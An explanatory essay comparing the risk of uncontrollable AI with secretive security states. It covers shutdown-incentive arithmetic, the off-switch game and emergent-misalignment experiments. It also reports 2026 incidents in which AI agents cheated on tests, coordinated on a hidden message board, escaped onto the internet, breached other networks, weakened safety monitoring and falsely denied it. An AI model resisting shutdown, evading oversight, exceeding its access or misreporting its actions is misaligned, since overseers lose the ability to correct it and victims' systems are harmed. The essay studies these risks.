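# Uncontrollable Intelligent Machines and Secretive Security States: How the Two Risks Compare

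## The two risks and the question of comparing them

Since the mid-2000s, writers on the future of technology have compared two ways in which people could lose the power to govern themselves. In the first, engineers build AI systems so capable that nobody can correct or stop them. In the second, a state's military, intelligence and police bodies gather power in secret until courts, legislatures and voters can no longer restrain them. Writers who take both risks seriously disagree about whether they are a single problem of unchecked power, separate problems that make each other worse, or problems that compete for the same limited money and attention.

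The worry about uncontrollable intelligent machines is as old as computing, and the fear of secret state power is older. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, traces the worry about machines to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

### Machines that nobody can correct

In this debate, an intelligent machine is an AI system that can pursue goals and act over many steps with little human direction. The usual technical term is "agent". Companies already sell agents that can create files, take actions on the web and hand part of a job to another agent. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and nobody has built it yet. Earlier writers used the term "Singularity" for the point at which machines surpass humans and change becomes unpredictable.

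A machine is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its makers or users intended. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday example of an Air Canada customer chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. The airline had intended the chatbot to follow its rules, and the failure involved no malice and not much intelligence.

Misalignment can also arise during training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded reaching the coin and reaching the spot equally, and the agent had learned to reach the spot.

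Loss of control begins when nobody can switch off a misaligned AI system, though writers put the threshold in different places. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower threshold. It requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". One policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events, called the term "poorly defined to date". The same paper presents a scale from the testing organisation Apollo Research. "Deviation" covers harm too small to have national consequences, "bounded" loss of control covers severe damage that people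 could still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

How people lose control matters as well as how much they lose. In active loss of control, a machine works around the people overseeing it. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions to machines, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until those decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. This overlaps with what some writers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as machines replace them in the economy, culture and government.

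Alignment and control are related but separate. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a machine perfectly aligned with its developer stays controllable, but that developers might keep an unaligned machine in check with enough safety measures. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they apply the definition to individuals, companies, governments and humanity as a whole. Under this definition, one party can have control while another has lost it. If a machine obeys a dictator completely, it is aligned with its user, but the dictator's subjects have still lost control of their lives. It therefore makes sense to use "loss of control" for institutions too, to mean that people can no longer correct or stop a machine or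 an agency that acts against their interests.

### Three grades of state danger

The national security state consists of the military, intelligence and police bodies that work largely in secret, together with the laws and contractors that support them. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since spies could evade wiretaps they knew about. But secrecy also hides errors and abuses from the people whose job is to correct them. Writers who warn about this often treat three very different conditions as one.

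The mildest version of the security-state risk is a secret agency inside a democracy. The agency may stretch or break the law, but elections, courts and newspapers continue to function, so people can still leak information, sue or vote.

In an authoritarian surveillance state, the rulers direct surveillance at anyone who might replace them, and no independent court or fair election can stop them. Such states usually develop under autocracy, which is common. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, the democracy research institute V-Dem classes about half the world's countries as autocratic. In a fifth of countries, citizens do not vote for party leaders or legislators at all. These figures describe forms of government, though, and an autocracy may lack the money or skill to watch its people closely.

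Totalitarianism, as 80,000 Hours describe it, is the complete, enforced subservience of a whole population to the state, maintained through mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology. They call it stable when it can last indefinitely, which they take to mean centuries, millennia or longer. No regime has come near that. The Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population, ruled for four years, and the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve. Foreign rivals, resistance at home or the death of a leader with no adequate successor have so far stopped any such regime from lasting unchanged for much more than a century.

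A wiretapping scandal in a democracy is weak evidence about the risk of permanent tyranny. According to 80,000 Hours, that outcome requires a totalitarian regime to emerge, then dominate a large part of the world, then entrench itself against every later challenge. A scandal shows that a secret agency can overstep its authority and hide the fact for a while, but it provides very little evidence about whether a ruler could defeat foreign rivals or arrange a succession that never fails. Known scandals are also a biased sample, because the public learns of them through leakers, reporters and courts, which are checks that a totalitarian state removes. An exposed abuse is therefore partly evidence of danger and partly evidence that correction still works, and counting such abuses can't give a rate for stable totalitarianism.

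80,000 Hours think the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future may be for someone to take over an already powerful country and entrench themselves there. Democratic security agencies matter to this risk because whoever took over would inherit their equipment, legal powers, trained staff and files.

The same caution applies to machines. Bengio and colleagues separate today's unintended outputs from the extreme scenarios, which would require machines to have far greater capabilities and use them skilfully against oversight. The Air Canada chatbot's failure belongs with the unintended outputs and is not a small version of an extreme scenario. A fair comparison matches risks of similar severity. Much of the argument on this topic has gone wrong by comparing the worst imaginable machine with an ordinary spy agency, or the worst imaginable state with an ordinary software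 fault.

### AI companies as a third holder of power

Comparing only machines and states leaves out the firms that build the machines. Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who argued that AI serves the interests of a "handful of companies" with the data and infrastructure to make it. Bengio and colleagues report that these firms keep much of the information about their training data, safety problems and internal test results proprietary. An outsider trying to judge a company's model is in a similar position to a legislator trying to judge a spy agency, except that the information is commercially confidential rather than classified.

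People disagree about who should check them. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued that industry should write the first rules because nobody in government "can get it right". Writers for the Carnegie Council likened that to letting the fox guard the henhouse. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This spreads power more widely but makes misuse harder to prevent and trace.

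Companies can figure in either risk, although they have no police or army and face competitors and courts. A firm might build the machine that escapes or supply a security state with its tools, or its own people might try to take over. Power concentration is the general term for a very small group gaining lasting control over a country or the world, whether the group starts in government or in a company. One route to it is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes the state with AI doing the work that human supporters used to do.

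### How the two fears met

In a 1932 interview quoted by the Carnegie Council writers, the Russian novelist Yevgeny Zamyatin called his best-known novel, *We*, a warning against a double threat, "the hypertrophic power of the machines and the hypertrophic power of the State" (hypertrophic means overgrown). The novel is about growing disobedience in a totalitarian surveillance society. Zamyatin had himself asked Stalin for permission to emigrate, and he left for Paris in November 1931 (New Statesman, 2021). The machines he had in mind seem to have been factories, tanks, aeroplanes and poison gas, all of which people operated, and he feared that they would turn a human being into a number. It would be a stretch to credit him with the later idea of a machine with aims of its own.

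That idea is central to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in the magazine *Wired*. Bill Joy, who was chief scientist at the computer firm Sun Microsystems, feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He thought computing power might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030.

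Joy built much of the article around a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He learned only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski argued that if machines could do everything better than people, either the machines would make their own decisions or some humans would keep control of them.

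Machines could come to make society's decisions without revolting. People would let them choose because they choose better, society would grow too complicated for human minds to run, and eventually switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". If humans keep control instead, large systems would belong to a tiny elite that no longer needs anybody else's labour. That elite might exterminate everyone else if it were ruthless, or look after them like domestic animals if it were kind.

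Kaczynski's argument treats the two risks as alternatives. If people avoid being controlled by machines, they end up controlled by the machines' owners. The argument is powerful, but it leaves out two other outcomes. Control could stay widely shared, or an elite could use machines to take power and then lose control of them.

Joy feared individuals and small groups more than machines or governments. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but the new technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups could do damage on a scale once reserved for states. He also noted that government laboratories had built the weapons of the twentieth century, while commercial firms were developing the new technologies. His article quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who describes the state as a possible protector. Moravec argues that robot industries would price humans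 out of existence in a free market, but that taxation might delay this, perhaps for a long while.

Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which means choosing not to develop technologies that are too dangerous. He rejected defensive shields because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as what they guarded against. He cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons, which treaties later formalized. But checking compliance with a ban on commercial technology would require surveillance of companies and computer networks. Joy conceded that this would reduce privacy and freedom of action, and he expected strong resistance.

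Five years later, in September 2005, Kurzweil's optimistic *The Singularity Is Near* came out. That December, the press first reported that the US National Security Agency had been wiretapping people without warrants. The timing was a coincidence, but it put both worries in front of the same readers. In 2008 the academic volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* covered both, with one chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky on artificial intelligence and another by the economist Bryan Caplan on totalitarianism.

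### What would show that they belong together

The fact that a publication covers both risks is only weak evidence that they are related. Five tests provide better evidence, though their results may differ. Shared causes would be a reason to treat the risks as one problem. Even without shared causes, the risks would be linked if they strongly affected each other or if their remedies conflicted.

The most obvious cause the two risks might share is delegation. A principal hands a task to an agent, which may be a person, an organization or a machine, and the agent may serve other ends. According to Chin and colleagues, anyone who wants to stay in control must be able to set and reset goals, sense what is happening, decide and intervene, have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and keep their subordinates' goals close enough to their own. A legislature can lose sight of what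 a spy agency is doing, much as a developer can with a model. But these requirements also apply to schoolteachers and farmers, so the fact that both risks fit them proves little. The comparison depends on whether the failures resemble each other in detail.

Whether the two risks affect each other is a separate question from what they have in common. 80,000 Hours judge that most plausible routes to stable totalitarianism, and possibly all of them, use advanced AI. If so, progress in AI raises the risk from states. Secretive states could in turn raise the risk from machines by racing to deploy systems they do not understand, or a strong state could lower it by restraining reckless developers.

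The likelihood and severity of the two risks are hard to compare because the evidence takes different forms. Historians of state terror have archives and mass graves, while researchers studying machine risk have had mostly experiments. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 such studies, covering systems available up to mid-2025, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". They were grading the evidence, not estimating a probability, and newer systems have since overtaken the ones they covered. They also warn regulators against applying one standard of proof to every kind of risk, because a danger with complex causes will look less well supported than an equally grave one with simple causes. The same allowance should be made for stable totalitarianism, since it has no recorded case either.

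The test of a remedy for one danger is whether it worsens the other. Joy's inspectors are an early example of a remedy that might. 80,000 Hours raises a similar worry that a totalitarian movement might capture international bodies with the power to monitor AI development, and admits it is unsure how to make this trade-off.

People readily claim that concern about one risk draws attention away from the other, but they offer little evidence. The Carnegie Council writers complain that "excessive fixation" on the technology's own risks draws discussion away from who holds power over it. Someone worried about misalignment could likewise complain that debates over surveillance distract from misalignment. Either complaint needs evidence that concern or money moved from one cause to the other, because interest in both could just as well rise together.

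## How capable machines could escape human control

The argument that a machine could escape human control has several steps, and a reader can accept the early ones while doubting the later ones. Engineers train a machine by rewarding what it does, but they cannot use training to install the aims they would choose, so the machine may end up with a different aim. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so a machine that plans ahead has a reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off. If it is capable enough to do both, people may no longer be able to correct it. The argument does not assume that the machine is conscious or hates anyone.

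Two works published in 2008 set out most of this argument before anyone had built a machine to which it clearly applied. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The other is Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which he put online in 2007, a few months before it appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence.

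### What training leaves open

Engineers shape a modern AI model's values through training rather than writing them in line by line. They choose a way of scoring the model's output, run the model on a vast number of examples and adjust its internal numbers to raise the score. Training keeps whatever internal process earns good scores. If two processes would earn the same scores on the training examples, engineers cannot use those scores to select the one they intended. The coin-collecting agent in the previous section went wrong in this way.

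Yudkowsky worried most about engineers who wrongly think they understand what they have built. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the "mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly" opens an obvious path to global catastrophe. His main example was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted to train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as those machines' values. Yudkowsky asked whether a network that had learned to tell smiles from frowns would also classify a tiny drawing of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a very powerful machine could get its best score by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

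The timing matters in this example. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing things that please people, so it passes every test. The fault appears once the machine has an easier way to produce smiles than pleasing people, and by then it may also be able to stop its makers from changing it.

Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecular drawing for a face. He is probably right about recognition, but a machine that can tell faces from drawings may still have learned to pursue a broad category that includes both.

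Yudkowsky also told a story about an army project in which researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the researchers had photographed the tanks in cloudy weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, and Gwern, an independent researcher who spent years looking for a primary source, concluded that it is an urban legend. The coin experiment is better evidence for the same point because it actually took place.

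These are all technical failures, in which the machine does something its makers did not ask for. Yudkowsky distinguished them from philosophical failures, in which the makers ask for the wrong thing. Programmers who believed that communism would make people happy might instruct a machine to bring it about. Because they had specified communism rather than happiness as the goal, the machine could not drop the plan if people turned out to be miserable. He noted that the first communists were also idealists, and that they could not learn from the Soviet Union because it did not yet exist.

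### Why different aims lead to similar behaviour

In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) predicted that a sufficiently powerful chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He chose chess as his example because it seems so harmless. Nobody would have to program this behavior. The robot would pick whichever actions lead to the most good chess, and because it can't play while it is off, it would pick actions that keep it running. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends.

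The robot also has reason to acquire resources, because more energy, matter and time allow more chess, and its goal gives no weight to whoever had those things before. It has reason to preserve its goal too. If the owner rewrites the robot to play draughts, it will play less chess, which is a loss by the standard of its current goal. This is a problem for anyone hoping to repair a misaligned machine, because the repair consists of changing the goal.

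Omohundro went further and argued that machines would drift towards this single-minded pattern even if their makers had built them differently. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive round that circle for ever, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem in economics, an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of one numerical score.

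This last step is the weakest. The theorem describes an ideal that a real machine may never approach, and it puts no limits on what the score rewards. A machine whose score went up when it accepted correction would also satisfy the theorem. Omohundro allows for this in his abstract, where he defines the drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a more cautious modern version of the argument. Resources and continued operation can become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power. The open questions are how strong the incentive is and what could offset it.

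### The arithmetic of a shutdown

Suppose a machine has a 0.9 probability of finishing its task if people leave it running, and a 0.2 probability of being switched off first. Its probability of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if it leaves the off switch alone and 0.9 if it blocks the switch. A machine that ranks plans only by their chance of finishing the task will therefore rank blocking the switch higher, whatever the task is.

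The gap of 18 percentage points is the chance of interruption multiplied by the chance of success (0.2 × 0.9). A machine therefore has only a weak incentive to block a switch that people hardly ever use. With a 1% chance of shutdown, the gap would be 0.9 points. The incentive grows with competence. At the original 20% chance of shutdown, a machine that could finish only half its tasks would gain 10 points by blocking the switch, compared with 18 points for one that could finish 90%.

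Oversight can reverse the result. Suppose overseers always shut down a machine they catch trying to block the switch. If they catch one attempt in five, blocking is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the same as accepting, so blocking is better only if they catch fewer. Catching a quarter of attempts would remove the incentive in this example. However, the threat of shutdown also gives a machine a reason to hide its attempts, so the overseers' success rate may fall after they measure it.

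Another remedy is to reward the machine for shutting down. If shutdown earned as much as success, the machine would have no reason to resist it, but if shutdown earned slightly more, the machine would have a reason to cause it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley seeks an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when they must give something up to do so.

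### How uncertainty can make a machine accept correction

In the arithmetic above, a shutdown is just bad luck. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats it as information. The robot in the paper aims to do what is good for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act immediately without asking the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

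This changes the result in the earlier example. Suppose that finishing the task helps people in four cases out of five and harms them in the fifth, and that the robot cannot tell which case it is in. A helpful finish counts as +1 and a harmful one as −1. The human presses the switch only in the harmful cases. If the robot accepts the switch, its expected value is still 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it blocks the switch, it also finishes the harmful tasks, and its expected value falls to 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.54. Accepting the switch now has the 0.18 advantage that blocking it had before.

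Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to wait as Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0). Here U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. They prove that with a perfectly rational human, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident of one.

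Real people make mistakes, and the result weakens as they make more. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible because the car has little doubt about where to go and the toddler has poor judgement. In the numerical example, 20% of tasks do harm. If the human is equally likely to err in helpful and harmful cases, waiting for the human's decision is better for the robot only if the human errs less than 20% of the time. If the robot believes, perhaps mistakenly, that only 2% of its tasks are harmful, it stops deferring to anyone who errs more than 2% of the time.

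The paper's general formula has the same structure. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C). The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's permission tracks the action's real value. The second grows with the size of the robot's estimate, |μ|, and with Pr(C), the probability that the human overrules it.

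Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a robot with no idea would be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence supports lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company selling such machines would therefore have to give up some performance for safety.

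Later work found gaps in the result. In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot could learn in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine may have a reason to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine might not value learning at all, or might not be sure that watching people will teach it their real preferences.

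A more basic limit is that the game begins with a robot that already aims at the human's good, which training does not guarantee. The mathematics describes a machine that would accept correction, but engineers still have to find out how to build one.

### Experiments on misaligned models

Experiments can test whether training produces aims nobody asked for. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

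In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a model on coding tasks with a flawed grader that did not detect one kind of cheating. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time, while a comparison model almost never tried to cheat. Sabotage of oversight rose in the model that had learned to cheat and fell in the comparison model, so learning to cheat was probably the cause. Because the researchers set up the flawed grader on purpose, the 80% figure does not show how often ordinary training goes wrong.

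Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training does lead to broad misbehaviour, but affects some questions much more than others. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better in general. They could use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict some of the differences in how well it would behave afterwards. This suggests that the bad behaviour depends partly on what the model learned in earlier training. Developers might be able to anticipate it, but they can't count on removing it by adjusting how fast the model learns.

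### The incidents of 2026

Cases outside such planned experiments became public in 2026. That spring, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a group of its models when they began to swap ideas about how to cheat on the tests. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the models used a message board they set up inside the company's systems, and eventually they reached the internet. Staff did not notice for weeks. Two days after staff cleaned up the system, the models got out again unnoticed. OpenAI shut them down only after they broke into another AI company's network in July.

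By the standard of Chin and colleagues, OpenAI's control was poor because it noticed the problem weeks late and its first intervention failed, though a later one worked. The episode fits two of the researchers' claims, that people can lose some control to machines far below superintelligence and that they can do so without any machine gaining control in their place.

In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases under a new framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Four more cases in October, which involved financial, medical and government data, brought the published total to 19, most of them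 from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The news outlet Information Age reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

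Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from the nineteen cases, because they do not know how many faults went unnoticed among the enormous number of tasks OpenAI's agents carry out. OpenAI also disclosed the cases voluntarily. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. The delays are more informative than the total, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its agents under control and still took weeks or months to notice what some of them had done.

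An earlier catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, was more reassuring. It scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and found 25 incidents with elements of both. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all these incidents.

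Later that year, new evidence undermined that reassurance. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One of the agents then falsely denied it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers read it for signs of trouble, but this kind of monitoring has also become harder. OpenAI's tests of its Astra model found that this reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before, according to Fortune.

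### Whether machines are capable enough

A machine with a reason to avoid correction poses little danger if it lacks the skill to do so. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest simulated company network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The designers had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

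The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The testers had also told the models to attack, so the result is strong evidence of ability but doesn't show whether a model would attack unprompted. The spring incident comes closer to showing both, because models that OpenAI had set to answer test questions broke into a real company's network.

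How long people have to respond also depends on how fast capabilities grow. Yudkowsky compared an AI that improves itself to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reactor's chain reaction grew or died out depended on how many further reactions each reaction set off on average. If each improvement to an AI leads to 0.9994 further improvements, the first one sets off a chain of about 1,700 and then the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006, the chain can grow without limit. An outside observer would see almost no difference between the two numbers, so slow progress is poor evidence that progress will stay slow. The comparison doesn't provide an estimate of the number for AI, where each new improvement may be harder to find than the last and may have to wait for experiments or computer chips.

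### Over-persistence or a bid for power

OpenAI said the agents' behaviour in the October cases might be "benign" over-persistence, although it had no satisfying explanation. Developers train agents to finish tasks, so an agent that meets a barrier keeps looking for a way round it, much as an overeager contractor might force a locked door to finish on time. On this view, the incidents are product faults that engineers can fix like any others. Much of the record fits this explanation. Cheating on a test gets a model a better result, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the models planned anything beyond that.

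But Omohundro's argument holds even if a machine has no wish for power. His chess robot resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from playing chess, which is over-persistence in a machine with more options. A break-in does the same harm to its victims whether the agent wanted power or was only trying to finish its task. The OpenAI training experiment is also evidence against treating each incident as a separate fault, since a model rewarded only for its coding scores also became more likely to sabotage oversight.

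If the milder reading is right and an agent's aims end with each task, the danger is more limited, because the agent has no use for resources next year and no reason to protect itself once the task is over. An agent would seek lasting power only if it had an aim that carried over from one task to the next. Evidence of such an aim would be an agent gathering access it did not need for its current work, or keeping itself running after the work was finished. A false denial is consistent with either reading, because an agent with no lasting aim might still conceal a shortcut to get its current work accepted.

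Even an agent with a lasting aim would still be far from escaping human control. Sienicki and Sienicki break the route to catastrophe into stages: a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, and finally people cannot recover. They insist that evidence for one stage does not support the whole route. The 2026 incidents had real effects, and some early interventions failed, but staff did shut down the spring agents, which ran on computers that OpenAI owned and could disconnect. No published case comes close to a permanent escape, which would require a machine to find computing power elsewhere and keep it, despite people's efforts to take it away, for as long as the machine depended on them for electricity and repairs.

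Sienicki and Sienicki suggest tracking the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and stop them. They admit that neither has an agreed unit of measurement. The gap may widen without causing disaster if the safeguards began with a wide margin, and it may already be unsafe even if it is steady. The Security Institute's tests measure AI capabilities in some detail, but the public has little information about the human side beyond the dates on OpenAI's disclosures.

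## How secret security agencies escape public control

The public record on secret agencies is older and fuller than the one on intelligent machines, because congressional investigators, judges and leakers have made public the files of several American programmes. The officials in those files thought they were protecting the country, and few wanted to overthrow anybody. But by hiding their methods from the country's enemies, they also hid them from the people who could have told them to stop. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has published an unusual amount about its agencies' misconduct. Agencies elsewhere may behave better or worse.

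### How secrecy weakens each check

The process starts when an official makes the routine decision to classify a document because its release could damage national security. Anyone who then releases it without permission can go to prison. The official usually works for the agency whose conduct the document describes. American rules forbid classifying something to conceal a crime or spare an agency embarrassment, but outsiders can't enforce that rule on a document they can't see. Officials also have good reason to classify when in doubt, since classifying too much rarely gets anyone into trouble and releasing a real secret may end a career.

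Overseers of a secret security agency depend on it for most of what they know. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on government applications to spy on particular people. Its judges normally hear only the government's side, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect Americans' phone records on condition that analysts searched them only for numbers with a suspected link to terrorism. In early 2009, the government admitted that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the condition. The government had misdescribed the list to the court since 2006. Judge Reggie Walton, who sat on the court, wrote that the agency had broken the privacy rules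 so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively".

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves more than 99% of applications, but critics who call it a rubber stamp are a little unfair. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, reported that over three months in 2013 the judges had required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications. However, he also told The Washington Post that year that the court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government gave it, because it could not investigate for itself.

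Other overseers also depend on what the government tells them. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance, and the government promised to use the new definition narrowly. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, later reviewed the law in the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which relies on the government's own report that it has kept this promise.

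Governments can also keep their interpretation of a law secret. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed the FBI to demand business records "relevant to" an investigation. In 2006 the surveillance court accepted that practically all Americans' phone records were relevant, because analysts might later need some of them. An ordinary reader of the statute would not have guessed this, and the court wrote no full explanation until August 2013, after a leak. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, told the Senate in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered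 "No, sir", and then "not wittingly", which Wyden knew was wrong but could not publicly correct.

Secret programmes are also hard to challenge in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had brought against a surveillance law, because they could not prove that the government would intercept their own calls, any proof of which was classified.

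Secret programmes can outlast the leaders who approved them. At the end of the Second World War, army codebreakers wanted to keep receiving copies of the international telegrams they had read under wartime censorship. Three telegraph companies agreed to supply them, although their lawyers had doubts. The companies obtained assurances from the secretary of defense in 1947 and from his successor in 1949. This arrangement, Operation SHAMROCK, passed to the NSA when President Truman created the agency in 1952. By the 1970s, analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month to read.

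The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, found no sign that the companies had asked for assurances again after 1949. It also could not establish that any president after Truman had known about SHAMROCK. The program would continue until someone decided to stop it, and most of the people with the authority to do so had probably never heard of it.

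Exposing a secret programme may lead Congress to legalize much of it. In December 2005 *The New York Times* reported that President George W. Bush had authorized the NSA to listen to some of Americans' international calls and read their emails without warrants. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that gave parts of this programme, known internally as Stellarwind, a legal basis, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The law also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their past help. But it gave judges a role and required regular reports to Congress, so it strengthened oversight as well as legalizing surveillance.

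### How long three programmes stayed hidden

The dates below come from the Church Committee, the government's own later disclosures and the oversight board's 2014 report on telephone records.

| Programme | Began | Public learned of it | Ended | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation SHAMROCK | August 1945 | Summer and autumn 1975 | May 1975 | 30 years |
| Warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | December 2005 | January 2007, when the surveillance court took over supervision | 4 years 2 months |
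| Bulk telephone records | October 2001, with court approval from May 2006 | June 2013 | November 2015 | 11 years 8 months |

Some of these dates are a matter of judgement. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a huge database of phone calls, but the government would not confirm it and some phone companies disputed the details. Proof came only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents, including a court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day.

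The two later programmes ran for much longer in secret than they did after the public learned of them. The wiretapping continued for about 13 months after disclosure and the telephone programme for 29. SHAMROCK ended before the public learned of it, a few months after the Senate set up its investigation. The typical delay is probably longer than these three cases suggest, because they leave out programmes that are still secret. One that began in 2005 would already have run for longer than two of the three.

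Official oversight did not expose any of these programmes on its own. The Church Committee investigated SHAMROCK, but the Senate created the committee after the press reported in December 1974 that the CIA was spying on Americans at home. Officials who doubted that the wiretapping was legal told *The New York Times* about it, and the paper held the story for about a year at the government's request.

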